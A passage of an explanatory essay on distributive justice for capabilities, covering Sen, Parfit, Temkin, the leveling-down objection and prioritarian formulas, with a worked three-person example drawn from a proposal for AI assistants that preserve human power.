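# Equality, priority and sufficiency as rules for distributing capability

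## Capability and the question of how to share it

In political philosophy and welfare economics, a distributive rule ranks the ways of distributing something valuable among people. One candidate for that valuable thing is capability, which is what a person is really able to do or be, as opposed to what that person owns or feels. Capability varies greatly between people. One person can read, travel, see a doctor and leave a bad job, while a neighbor can do little of this. Governments, aid agencies, parents and anyone else who influences these abilities must eventually judge which distribution of them is better. Philosophers have defended four main rules for doing so: strict equality, priority to the worse off, sufficiency and luck egalitarianism.

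The same problem has come up in artificial intelligence, where some researchers propose assistants designed to preserve and widen people's options. An assistant with a single user needs only a way to measure options. Once it affects several people, it also needs a rule for sharing options among them, which is easy to overlook when it is built into a formula.

### The metric and the rule

Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The Capability Approach* (2011) that a theory of distributive justice has at least two parts. The metric is the good that the theory compares between people, and the distributive rule specifies how that good ought to be spread. Each can vary without the other. Two members of a town council may agree to compare years of healthy life but disagree about whether everyone should have the same number or whether it is enough that nobody dies before seventy.

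The capability approach is a view about which metric to use in judging how well off people are. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) looked for cases in which the metrics then in use go wrong. One metric was utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a second person, a "pleasure-wizard". A policy of maximizing total utility would give more of the income to the pleasure-wizard, so the disabled person would get less income as well as less utility from each unit of it. Equalizing the two people's total utility would instead give more income to the disabled person, but not if that person has a cheerful temperament or has learned to expect little. The shortfall in utility would then disappear, and with it the claim to help, even though the person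 still could not get about.

John Rawls had proposed a different metric, "primary social goods", which are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By this metric too, a disabled person who has the same goods as everyone else has no special claim. According to Robeyns, Rawls defended this by arguing that a theory of justice should first work for people with needs in the normal range and then extend to harder cases. Sen thought this underrated the problem, which reaches well beyond a few hard cases because needs vary with health, climate, place, working conditions and even body size. He concluded that both metrics leave out "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community.

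### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

Later writers on the approach distinguish a functioning, which is a doing or being that a person has achieved (such as being well nourished, being educated or traveling), from the capability to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses a bicycle to show how goods turn into capabilities. People want a bicycle because it takes them places faster than walking, so the functioning is mobility. How much mobility an owner gets from it depends on "conversion factors", which can be personal, such as physical condition and whether the owner learned to ride; social, such as a custom that keeps women off bicycles; or environmental, such as the state of the roads.

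A charity that gives two neighbors identical bicycles equalizes their goods but may leave their capabilities very unequal. If one of them never learned to ride, a second bicycle won't help, but riding lessons or a bus line might.

Someone who can cycle but prefers to walk has the capability without the functioning. Sen illustrates this difference with fasting, in a passage the Encyclopedia quotes from a later book. A fasting person and a starving person both go hungry, but only the fasting person has the option to eat.

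A person's capability set consists of all the combinations of doings and beings that the person could choose among. The Encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could either hold a job with long hours or stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both. Listing these opportunities separately, rather than in combination, would overstate the parent's freedom.

### Why the rule stays open

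Sen proposed "basic capability equality" in his lecture, but described it as only a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality. He added that one can use an index of capabilities in several ways. One can equalize it, apply leximin (the rule that ranks distributions by their worst-off person, then by the second worst-off, and so on), or judge each claim by how much it would add to the index, much as a utilitarian does with utility.

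LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice* says that Sen was asking what egalitarians should equalize, if they are to equalize anything, and that he never committed himself to one distributive rule afterwards, probably because he distrusts complete theories of justice and prefers to compare actual injustices. That seems right about his considered position, though the lecture in which he asked the question argues for equality of capability more openly than this reading allows. Other capability theorists have chosen a rule. Martha Nussbaum, for example, sets thresholds that every government should guarantee. *Sen is not a capability theorist* (2015) describes as dominant the view that Sen offers capability as the best definition of individual welfare and treats the aggregation rule separately, though its title signals disagreement. Whoever is right about Sen, choosing capability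 as the metric does not by itself rank distributions. For example, it does not settle whether it is better for two people to have capability at levels 1 and 9 or for both to be at level 4.

The four rules are four ways of settling it:

- Strict equality: it is in itself bad if some people have less than others.
- The priority view: a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, whatever anyone else has.
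- The sufficiency view: what matters is that people have enough, where a threshold defines "enough".
- Luck egalitarianism: inequalities are unjust when they come from luck, and not when they come from choices for which people are responsible.

Equality, priority and sufficiency can be compared with the plain sum, which ranks distributions by their total and ignores who has what. Capability theorists have said little about responsibility. LibreTexts attributes this partly to their interest in global poverty, where blaming the poorest for their situation would be outrageous, but adds that this does not excuse theorists writing about affluent societies.

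### Four tests for a rule

Economists and social choice theorists, who study methods for combining many people's interests into one ranking, use formal conditions to compare rules. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, 2026) requires any measure of a population's power to meet versions of the four conditions below. In the examples, the first number is Dana's capability level and the second is Emil's.

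Anonymity requires that swapping people's names not change how good a distribution is, so (5, 2) and (2, 5) are equally good. A rule that gives extra weight to the eldest person, or to whoever pays for the service, violates this requirement. Anonymity in this form also leaves out history, so the two distributions still count as equally good even if Dana gambled her options away and Emil lost his in a flood.

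Under the Pareto principle, a distribution is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Moving from (5, 2) to either (6, 2) or (5, 3) is therefore an improvement. Heitzig and Potham require aggregate power to rise strictly whenever any one person's power rises, which is equivalent, though they do not use the name.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it does not reverse their order. If Dana and Emil start at (4, 1), moving one unit from Dana to Emil gives (3, 2), which is better. The principle does not settle whether moving from (10, 1) to (3, 2) is an improvement, since Dana would lose seven units so that Emil could gain one. Sen used these numbers to criticize leximin, which ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1) as firmly as it ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1). Pigou–Dalton is a much weaker condition, and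 a person can accept it while thinking that a loss of seven is too much for a gain of one.

Separability requires that the ranking of two distributions not depend on people who fare the same in both. Suppose Dana's level is fixed and Emil's will be either 2 or 5. A rule that minimizes the gap between them favors 5 for Emil if Dana is at 5, but 2 if Dana is at 2. The rule violates separability because its ranking depends on Dana's level, which the choice doesn't affect. Separability is attractive partly for practical reasons, since without it a decision about a village could depend on the condition of strangers whom the decision never affects. Someone who cares about how people stand relative to one another will object that Dana's level is part of what makes Emil's situation good or bad.

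With only two people, any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle is also separable, because when one person is unaffected, the other's gain determines which distribution is better. Separability adds a further requirement only when there are at least three people, two of whom have conflicting interests.

### Options instead of goals

One common plan for making an AI system helpful is to have it work out what a person wants and then help them get it. An "assistance game" is a formal model of this idea, in which the system starts out uncertain about the person's utility function and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true utility function that exists and can be identified, whereas people's goals change, and observers cannot reliably identify them or predict them with certainty. For example, a man who walks to the station every morning may be commuting,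 exercising or meeting a friend. An assistant that guesses wrong may arrange his day around a purpose he does not have. Keeping the footpath clear and the bus running would be of some use to him in any of these cases.

The proposed assistant would aim at a wide range of goals that people might have, without holding beliefs about which ones they do have. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that such an assistant would be both safe and useful. They provide proofs and toy models, leave empirical validation to later work, and call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also sketch a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly.

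Applying the idea requires a measure of how many options a person has. Earlier work used empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much a person's actions influence future states of the environment, which Heitzig and Potham trace to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. Formally, it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that the person's actions can carry about what happens next. If a person has four buttons and each reliably produces a different outcome, empowerment is two bits, but it drops to zero if the buttons are disconnected.

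Heitzig and Potham find that this measure lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and they build an alternative that takes the capability approach as its inspiration. For every possible goal they take the probability C that the person would attain it if he or she pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …),

with one term for each goal. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (they suggest 2), so that unreliable options count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the effective number of goals that the person can attain. If k goals are attainable for sure and no others are attainable at all, every C is 1 or 0 and the power is log₂ k bits: 0 bits for one goal, 1 bit for two, 3 bits for eight. Zero bits therefore means a single assured outcome and no choice about it. With ζ = 2 and no delay, eight goals that a person would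 each attain half of the time add up to 8 × ¼ = 2, which is one bit, the same as two certainties.

The probabilities depend on how the person actually behaves, including any mistakes, so the formula can reflect something like conversion factors. For example, a control panel adds little to its owner's power if the owner cannot operate it.

Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from independent choices add up. Someone who can choose among four meals and, separately, among eight films has 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Choices that restrict each other yield fewer bits. If job and childcare were compatible, the single parent described above would have four combinations (job, care, both, neither), or two bits. Without "both", the parent has three combinations, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

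This measure of capability deliberately counts every goal in the list alike, so a reliable choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid is worth one bit, the same as a reliable choice between two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the choice of washing liquid as its example of a morally neutral capability, and most capability theorists would leave it out or give it very little weight.

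### Five states for three people

Suppose an AI assistant affects three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and can bring about exactly one of five states. The table gives each person's power in bits and, in parentheses, the corresponding number of goals that person can reliably attain.

| State | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1) | 3 (8) | 9 (512) |
| B | 0 (1) | 5 (32) | 5 (32) |
| C | 1 (2) | 4 (16) | 6 (64) |
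| D | 2 (4) | 2 (4) | 3 (8) |
| E | 2 (4) | 2 (4) | 2 (4) |

Ana has no choice in A or B, which differ only in how Ben and Chloe fare. D and E differ only by one bit in Chloe's capability. The rules will differ on which of the five states is best. Some also require information that the table lacks. The sufficiency view requires a threshold, and luck egalitarianism requires an account of how Ana came to have so few options.

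The example assumes that the numbers are comparable between persons, so that two bits for Ana are as much power as two bits for Chloe. In favor of this assumption, Heitzig and Potham point out that each C lies between 0 and 1, which avoids the arbitrary scales of utility functions and stops any one person from outweighing the rest through unbounded utility. But the count also depends on which goals are on the list and how finely the assistant's model of the world divides things up. If the model treats every seat in Chloe's theater as a separate goal and lumps all of Ana's possible jobs together as one, Chloe gets extra bits that are worth little to anyone. Heitzig and Potham include the level of detail and the choice of goals among the places where such a system could go wrong.

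The choice of unit also affects the tests. Starting from A, transferring one bit from Chloe to Ana cuts Chloe's attainable goals from 512 to 256 and raises Ana's from one to two. In bits, this is an even exchange and an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle, but Chloe loses 256 goals and Ana gains one. Anyone who counts in bits has already assumed that doubling a person's options is worth the same whether they have one or hundreds.

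## Strict equality and the leveling-down objection

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used the term "telic" (short for "teleological") for egalitarians who believe that inequality is bad in itself. He contrasted them with "deontic" egalitarians, who also think we should sometimes aim for equal shares, but for some other moral reason, usually justice. Deontic egalitarians think the way an inequality came about can be wrong, but they don't think the inequality is bad in itself.

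The difference matters most when nobody caused the inequality. Suppose some people are about to share out resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unequally among them. If they wanted equal shares only to avoid favoritism, they have no reason to redistribute the resources, because nobody has favored anyone. A telic egalitarian does have a reason, since the result is just as unequal as if a person had caused it.

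Parfit also imagined a world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half the people are at level 100 and half at level 200. Would it be better if everyone were at 140? A telic egalitarian can say yes, although the average would fall from 150 to 140. A deontic egalitarian can't say this on grounds of equality, because no one has done anything wrong. But the scope of the telic view is hard to limit. If inequality is bad in itself, it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people now, and some readers will think that this has nothing to do with equality.

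In state D of the example, Ana and Ben each have two bits of power and Chloe has three. On the telic view, this gap counts against D however it arose. A deontic egalitarian would first ask how Chloe got her third bit. The gap is unjust if a housing clerk gave her an extra choice of apartment because they are cousins, but it may not be if she got the third bit by happening to grow up near a railway station.

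Strict equality is the claim that inequality would be bad even if it had no harmful effects. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, and it can put some people in the power of others, but a person can object to these effects without caring about equality itself.

### How much inequality a state contains

Applying strict equality beyond the simplest cases requires a measure of inequality. One such measure is the range, the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. It is 1 in D and 0 in E, where everyone has two bits.

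The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n²μ, where n is the number of people and μ is their average level. In D the three gaps are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4 when each pair counts twice. The average is 7/3, so the Gini coefficient is 4/(2 × 9 × 7/3) = 4/42, or about 0.10. In E it is 0.

The philosopher Larry Temkin preferred to start from individual complaints, which people have when they are worse off than someone else through no fault of their own. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson 2020) sets out the version Temkin found most natural, in which a person has a complaint against everyone who is better off, and the badness of inequality is the sum of the gaps between each person and everyone better off. The reasoning is that if being worse off than one person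 is bad, being worse off than two should be even worse. One could also compare each person only with the best-off person. The table gives all four measures for the five states, assuming that nobody is worse off through their own fault.

| State | Power in bits | Range | Gini | Complaints against everyone better off | Complaints against the best off only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 18 | 15 |
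| B | 0, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 5 | 0.30 | 10 | 7 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure ranks A last and E first, but the rankings of B and C vary. B and C are equally unequal by the range and by the sum of complaints against everyone better off. The Gini coefficient is higher for B, because the same gaps are larger relative to its lower average. C is more unequal when everyone is compared only with the best-off person, because Ben has a complaint in C but none in B.

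With three people, the sum of complaints against everyone better off is always twice the range, since the middle person's distances to the two ends add up to the range. With four people, the sum can change while the range stays the same. If the four go from having 0, 0, 0 and 9 bits to having 0, 0, 9 and 9, the range remains 9. The sum of complaints rises from 27 to 36, because two people now each have a complaint against two others, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Whether inequality has gone up or down therefore depends on the measure.

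The measures also treat growth differently. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* compares a society with people at levels 20 and 10 to one with people at 2,000 and 1,000. Temkin thinks the second contains more inequality because the gap is 1,000 instead of 10, even if it is the better society overall. If half the people in each society are at each level, the Gini coefficient is the same in both.

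The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. If we count attainable goals instead of bits, B becomes 1, 32 and 32, and C becomes 2, 16 and 64. The Gini coefficient is then about 0.32 for B and 0.50 for C, so C is now the more unequal state. An egalitarian who wants to distribute power therefore has to decide what to count before judging which state is more equal.

The comparison of D with E does not depend on any of this. Everyone has the same amount in E, so inequality in E is zero on every measure and in any unit.

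### The objection step by step

D and E differ only in that Chloe has one bit more in D. Making a distribution more equal in this way, by lowering the better off while nobody gains, is leveling down. The leveling-down objection to strict equality goes as follows:

1. If inequality is in itself bad, then removing it makes a situation better in at least one respect, however the change comes about.
2. D contains inequality and E does not, so moving from D to E would be better in one respect.
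3. The move would be better for nobody in any respect. Ana and Ben would keep their two bits, and Chloe would lose one.
4. Nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for no one in any respect.
5. So the move would not be better in any respect. This contradicts step 2, and inequality is therefore not in itself bad.

Parfit's own example was eyesight. If it is bad in itself that some people can see and others can't, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for the blind. In a world where one of every pair of newborn twins was blind, he was inclined to think it justified to redistribute sight by transplanting one eye from the sighted twin to the other. But he found it hard to believe that a change that only took sight away could be good in any way.

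Parfit named the objection, but Temkin observes that it had long been common in anti-egalitarian writing. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp cites earlier versions, including one in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Most egalitarians agree that moving from D to E would be wrong, so the objector must show that the move would not be good in any respect. The objection also applies to accidents. If a flood washed away the footbridge that gave Chloe her extra options, a telic egalitarian would have to regard the loss as good in one respect, which the objector denies.

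Steps 2 and 5 follow from the others, so one can respond only by giving up the belief that inequality is in itself bad, rejecting step 4, or denying that step 3 describes the case correctly. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive. He suggested that those it convinces become deontic egalitarians or adopt the priority view, which gives equality no value of its own.

Deontic egalitarians may not escape this objection. According to Parfit, they can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, replies that this would be a peculiar form of egalitarianism. If an inequality is unjust because of how someone produced it, justice gives people a reason to undo it, and that reason remains even when the only way to undo it is to take something from the better off. If the clerk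 can't give Ana and Ben an extra choice of apartment, justice may still count in favor of withdrawing Chloe's. A deontic egalitarian can avoid leveling down by restricting the duty to cases in which someone gains, but must then explain why the duty doesn't apply in other cases.

### Equality as one value among several

The most common reply is that equality isn't the only thing that matters. A pluralist egalitarian also cares about how much people have in total, and so can say that E is better than D in terms of equality but worse overall because people have less. Temkin, for example, thinks that a world in which everyone is blind would be in one respect better than a world in which half are, but he would not blind anyone.

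Parfit distinguished moderate egalitarians, who think that a gain for some people which harms nobody always outweighs the loss of equality, from strong egalitarians, who think that the loss of equality can sometimes be greater. The strong view violates the Pareto principle. Parfit argued that the moderate view need not be trivial, even though it never lets equality outweigh a harmless gain. If everyone is at 100, a moderate will welcome a change that raises half of them to 200, but can reject one that raises half to 200 and lowers the rest to 70, even though the gains are more than three times the losses. He thought these judgments were consistent because, when nobody is made worse off, the gains and the loss of equality "roughly march in step", so inequality can't grow much unless the better off gain a great deal.

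Suppose a moderate pluralist scores each of the five states by adding up everyone's bits and subtracting w points for each bit of complaint against someone better off. D scores 7 − 2w and E scores 6, so D beats E as long as w is less than ½. But D never comes first on its own. A, which has the largest total, scores highest when w is below ⅛, C when w is between ⅛ and ½, and E when w is above ½. Anyone who gives equality enough weight to reject C in favor of a more equal state therefore also gives it enough weight to level Chloe down.

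Gustafsson found that the limit on w becomes much tighter in a large population, because on this measure a small gain to one person can increase inequality enormously. If one person is at level 2 and everyone else is at level 1, that person's extra unit is a gain of one, but it gives every other person a complaint of one. In a town of 10,001 people, this makes 10,000 units of complaint. To avoid leveling down, a pluralist must give each unit a weight of less than one ten-thousandth, and the weight must approach zero as the population grows. Adding positive value for each pair of people who are equal, as the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggested for different reasons, makes the problem worse, because leveling down also creates more equal pairs.

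Measures based on averages avoid this. One such measure, for example, divides the sum of complaints by the number of people before subtracting it from the total. When one person in the town gains one unit, the total rises by 1 and the penalty by 10,000/10,001, which leaves a tiny net improvement. The score equals the total times one minus the Gini coefficient, which gives about 7.7 to C, 6.7 to B, 6.3 to D, and 6 each to A and E. So the measure ranks D above E. It still gives equality a substantial role, since it ranks C above A although A has the larger total. But dividing this way abandons Temkin's reason for adding complaints, which was that more of something bad is worse than less of it. In the town, 10,000 complaints now count for only about twice as much as one complaint would between two people.

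Pluralism thus answers anyone who accuses egalitarians of wanting to blind the sighted. O'Neill goes further and calls it a definitive response to the objection. But pluralists do not reject step 4, and they still have to say that Chloe's loss is in one respect an improvement, which is the claim the objection was about. Anyone who finds that claim absurd won't find it less so on learning that the loss is also bad in another respect.

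### Whether something can be better for no one

Temkin therefore attacks step 4, which he calls "the Slogan". He believes that much of the objection's force comes from it. On the relevant reading, one situation can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect. A weaker reading, on which a change that is better for nobody can't be better overall, would not rule out pluralist egalitarianism.

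His main counterexample concerns saints and sinners in the afterlife. Suppose, for illustration, that in one afterlife the saints are at level 8 and the sinners at 3, as they deserve. In another, the saints are still at 8 but the sinners are at 10. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, so according to the Slogan it is not worse in any respect. Yet many people think it is at least somewhat bad if mass murderers fare better than the kindest people who ever lived. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone, and inequality might make an outcome worse in the same way.

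The economist and philosopher John Broome accepted that the second afterlife may be worse, but argued that it is worse for somebody, because the saints suffer an injustice and suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin doubts this, since the saints might never find out about the sinners or, as saints, might be glad for them. He also considers a case with only sinners, who fare better than even saints would deserve. The outcome still seems unjust, but it would be odd to say that it is bad for the sinners. Broome answered that this kind of justice concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so there is no injustice if there are only sinners. Temkin thinks that this leaves out part of what people mean by desert. It implies, for example, that punishing everybody severely is not unjust as long as the innocent suffer less than the guilty.

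The example won't persuade someone who doesn't believe in desert, but Parfit, who didn't, still found it useful. He rejected the claim that it would have been better if Hitler had suffered for what he did, without anyone else knowing, because he thought people lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. He thought it would have been inadequate to reject the claim on the ground that Hitler's suffering would have been good for no one. If that ground doesn't settle the question of punishment, it is not clear why it should settle the question of equality.

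A second counterexample, also from Parfit, involves future people. One generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. If it saves, its children will be better off, but they will be different children because their parents conceive them later. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, because the parents gain and the children who grow up poorer would otherwise not have existed. Most people still think using up the resources is the worse policy.

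Defenders of the Slogan can restrict it to cases in which the same people exist whatever happens. That seems reasonable, and the Slogan would still cover Chloe, but the restriction doesn't help with the saints. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* argues instead that we can explain the value of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights by how they affect people, but not the value of equality of outcome. If that is right, the Slogan threatens fewer of the things that people care about than Temkin believes.

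Even if Temkin is right about the Slogan, he has shown only that something can be good without being good for anyone, not that equality is good in this way. The sinners get more than they deserve, which explains what is wrong in their case, but Chloe has done nothing to deserve less than three bits. Temkin's explanation is that being worse off than others through no fault of one's own is unfair, and that unfairness is bad. A person can accept this about most inequalities and still find nothing unfair in D if Ana and Ben could never have been given a third bit. Rejecting the Slogan leaves the two sides disagreeing directly about whether this kind of unfairness is bad, and neither can appeal to a general principle to settle it.

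### A conception of equality that respects the Pareto principle

Another possibility is to change what equality requires. Braynen and Christiano, in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, deny that a proper principle of equality implies that leveling down is an improvement. Their ideal is an equal division of all the good in the distribution with the highest average. The further another distribution is from this ideal, the more unjust it is.

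Among the five states, A has the highest average, with 12 bits among three people. The ideal is therefore 4 bits each. The simplest way to apply the idea is to add up how far people fall short of 4. The total shortfall is 5 bits in A, 4 in B, 3 in C, 5 in D and 6 in E. By this count E, the only perfectly equal state, is the worst of the five, and moving from D to E makes things worse even as regards equality. Step 2 of the objection is then false. (A mere sum of shortfalls ignores gains above 4, so a full version needs a finer measure of distance to ensure that every Pareto improvement counts as one.)

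Braynen and Christiano build a concern for how much people have into the ideal of equality itself, which raises the question of whether theirs is still a view about equality. Parfit compared a community in which everyone is equally well off with one in which everyone is equally badly off. He agreed that the second is clearly worse, but said that the reason can't be egalitarian, since neither contains any inequality. To someone who cares about how people stand relative to one another, Braynen and Christiano's ideal looks like pluralism with the two values combined under one name. But hardly anyone who demands equal pay or schooling would be satisfied with equally bad pay or schooling. If the principle is supposed to capture what such people want, it may be right to include a concern that the good not be wasted.

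Using the ideal as a benchmark also raises a problem specific to capability. Bits of power, unlike money, usually can't be divided into equal parts. None of the available states gives everyone four bits, and perhaps no policy could turn Chloe's 512 attainable goals into options for Ana. It is not obvious why injustice should depend on how far a society is from a distribution that nobody could bring about.

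### Status, domination and power over others

O'Neill accepts that inequality is not bad in itself but still considers himself an egalitarian. He thinks inequality is bad because of what it does to relations between people. It marks some people as inferior, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility, and damages fellow citizens' attitudes to one another. These effects are bad for egalitarian reasons, because they prevent people from living together as equals. Elizabeth Anderson has developed a similar view of equality as a social relation.

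On this account, leveling down is sometimes good in one respect. O'Neill compares a class-ridden society, where half the people are at 150 and half at 100, with a classless one where everyone is at 99. The second is worse for everyone overall, but people there don't have to bow to anyone, so it is better for many of them in some respects, and step 3 is false. He adds that equal social relations may also have value beyond their benefit to anyone, which means rejecting step 4 as well.

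O'Neill accepts the objection in only one kind of case. Suppose that the class society gives way to one in which everyone is at 75 and two equally badly off groups take turns oppressing each other. Levels are now equal, but there is at least as much servility and domination as before. O'Neill finds nothing good about this change. A telic egalitarian has to find something good in it, which O'Neill regards as a further reason to reject the telic view.

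His case for reducing inequality depends on the empirical claim, which he finds plausible, that reducing inequality almost always improves social relations and that such improvements are generally possible only where inequality falls. This is more convincing for some inequalities than for others. If Chloe's third bit is a choice between two films, taking it away probably does nothing for Ana and Ben's self-respect. The view also doesn't apply, as a matter of equality, to people who can't affect one another, such as those in the two halves of Parfit's divided world.

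The objection is weakest when some people's power consists of control over others. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe decide shared questions by majority vote, and that Chloe always wins because she has three votes while the others have one each. If she loses two votes and nobody else receives them, Ana can decide the outcome whenever Ben and Chloe disagree, which is half the time if they vote at random. This is leveling down in terms of votes, because Chloe has fewer and nobody has more. But Ana had no influence before and now has considerable influence, so the change is better for somebody and step 3 fails.

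Votes are a positional good, meaning that their value to one person depends on how many others have. *Priority and Position* argues that anyone who cares about people's absolute well-being has a reason to equalize shares of positional goods. So the example does not support strict equality in particular. Someone who thinks inequality as such is harmless can still object to Chloe's three votes because they make the others' votes count for less. Parfit similarly thought that the demand for equality is most plausible for legal and political equality and for status, and that his distinction between equality and priority does not apply to these goods.

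The objection is harder to assess when power is measured in bits. Suppose that Chloe's third bit is the ability to stop the ferry that Ana takes to work. If Chloe sometimes uses it, Ana can't rely on getting to work, so she has less power. Taking the ability away from Chloe would then raise Ana's total above two bits, and the result would not be E. But suppose that Chloe is kind and never stops the ferry. If the measure takes other people's likely behavior as given, Ana has two bits whether or not Chloe has this ability. The move from D to E then looks like pure leveling down, although in D Ana gets to work only because Chloe lets her. Anyone who thinks that this dependence is bad for Ana will conclude that the bits leave out something that matters to her, and that the move benefits her.

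Many of Chloe's other abilities, such as reading, cooking or choosing among films, take nothing from Ana, and the leveling-down objection still applies to them. It also matters who does the leveling. If an official takes control of the ferry from Chloe and keeps it, the three are more equal with one another, but Ana still needs the official's permission to get to work.

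## Priority to the worse off

The priority view favors Ana but doesn't imply that Chloe's loss is good in any way. Parfit defined the view as follows: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total benefit, also tend to help the badly off first, because such people are usually easier to help. On the priority view, there is a reason to help them first even when they are harder to help and would gain less.

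Parfit took his main example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a city would get the disabled child special treatment, while a suburb would let the healthy child flourish. Parfit put the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the disabled child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total (34 against 30), but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. An egalitarian might agree because the gap between the children is smaller in the city. Parfit asked whether helping the child would be just as urgent if he had no healthy sibling. He suspected that Nagel would say yes, in which case the reason to help is the child's own low level of well-being, not the gap.

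"Worse off" here refers to an absolute level. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high in the mountains find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to Ana matters just as much whether or not Chloe has more.

Richard Arneson gave a fuller version in a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002). On this version, a benefit has more moral value the larger it is and the lower the recipient's lifetime well-being would be without it. Parfit's sentence leaves open whether people count as worse off over their whole lives or only at the moment. Parfit also considered giving priority to the most urgent needs. Suppose one program would slightly relieve a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich, and another would send the poor on seaside holidays, which everyone involved would prefer to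 that much relief. Priority for urgent needs favors the treatment, while priority for the worse off favors the holidays. Parfit didn't find it absurd to favor the treatment, but he set aside priority for urgent needs because it can favor giving smaller benefits to people who are better off.

### The view as a formula

To turn the view into a rule, apply a function g to each person's level x and add up the results:

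g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines g as strictly increasing, so that more is always better, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. If g is the square root, for example, raising someone from 1 to 4 units adds one point to the score, and adding another point takes five more units, from 4 to 9.

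Parfit compared the priority view with the familiar claim that extra money benefits the rich less than the poor. The claim about money is an empirical generalization with exceptions, such as a disabled person who gets little out of any income. The priority view is a moral claim that a benefit of the same size always matters less if it goes to someone who is better off.

Any sum of this kind satisfies the Pareto principle, because raising one person's level raises one term and leaves the others unchanged. It satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle because a unit gained at a low level adds more to the score than a unit lost at a high level subtracts. It is separable because someone who fares the same in two distributions contributes the same term to both scores, and these terms cancel when the scores are compared. D therefore scores higher than E by the value of Chloe's third bit. The score has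 no term for inequality, so a prioritarian can deny that taking the bit away would be good in any respect.

Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any complete ranking that satisfies Pareto, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity must rank distributions by a sum of concave functions. Continuity means that if one distribution is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in people's levels.

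Utilitarians reject Pigou–Dalton because a transfer of equal benefits leaves the total unchanged. The philosopher Matthew Adler defends the principle by supposing that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, one person loses exactly what the other gains, so if people's levels affect the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person's claim must be stronger. A utilitarian can reply that levels don't matter and that the larger gain should win every conflict between two people. Anyone who accepts that must rank distributions by the plain sum. Adler's argument depends on the assumption that levels matter, so it gives people who doubt that assumption no reason to change their minds.

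Many egalitarians reject separability instead. One rule that violates it multiplies the lowest level by three, the middle level by two and the highest by one, and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90. If a third person, Rick, is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. Whether the rule supports the policy therefore depends on Rick's level, even if he lived in ancient Egypt. It would be strange if a government had to find out how well off ancient Egyptians were before adopting the policy.

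Temkin thinks it matters how well off people are compared with others. He imagines space travelers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. He thinks the travelers should be willing to sacrifice more if the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though their absolute level and their gain are the same in both cases. A prioritarian can answer that when others are worse off than the inhabitants, we regret that the asteroid can't go to them instead. That explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't justify a larger sacrifice in one of them.

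### Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak functions

Broome recalls that economists knew the priority view well when philosophers were only just discovering it. Many functions are concave, but economists mostly use two families of them.

The Atkinson functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, are

g(x) = x^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε),

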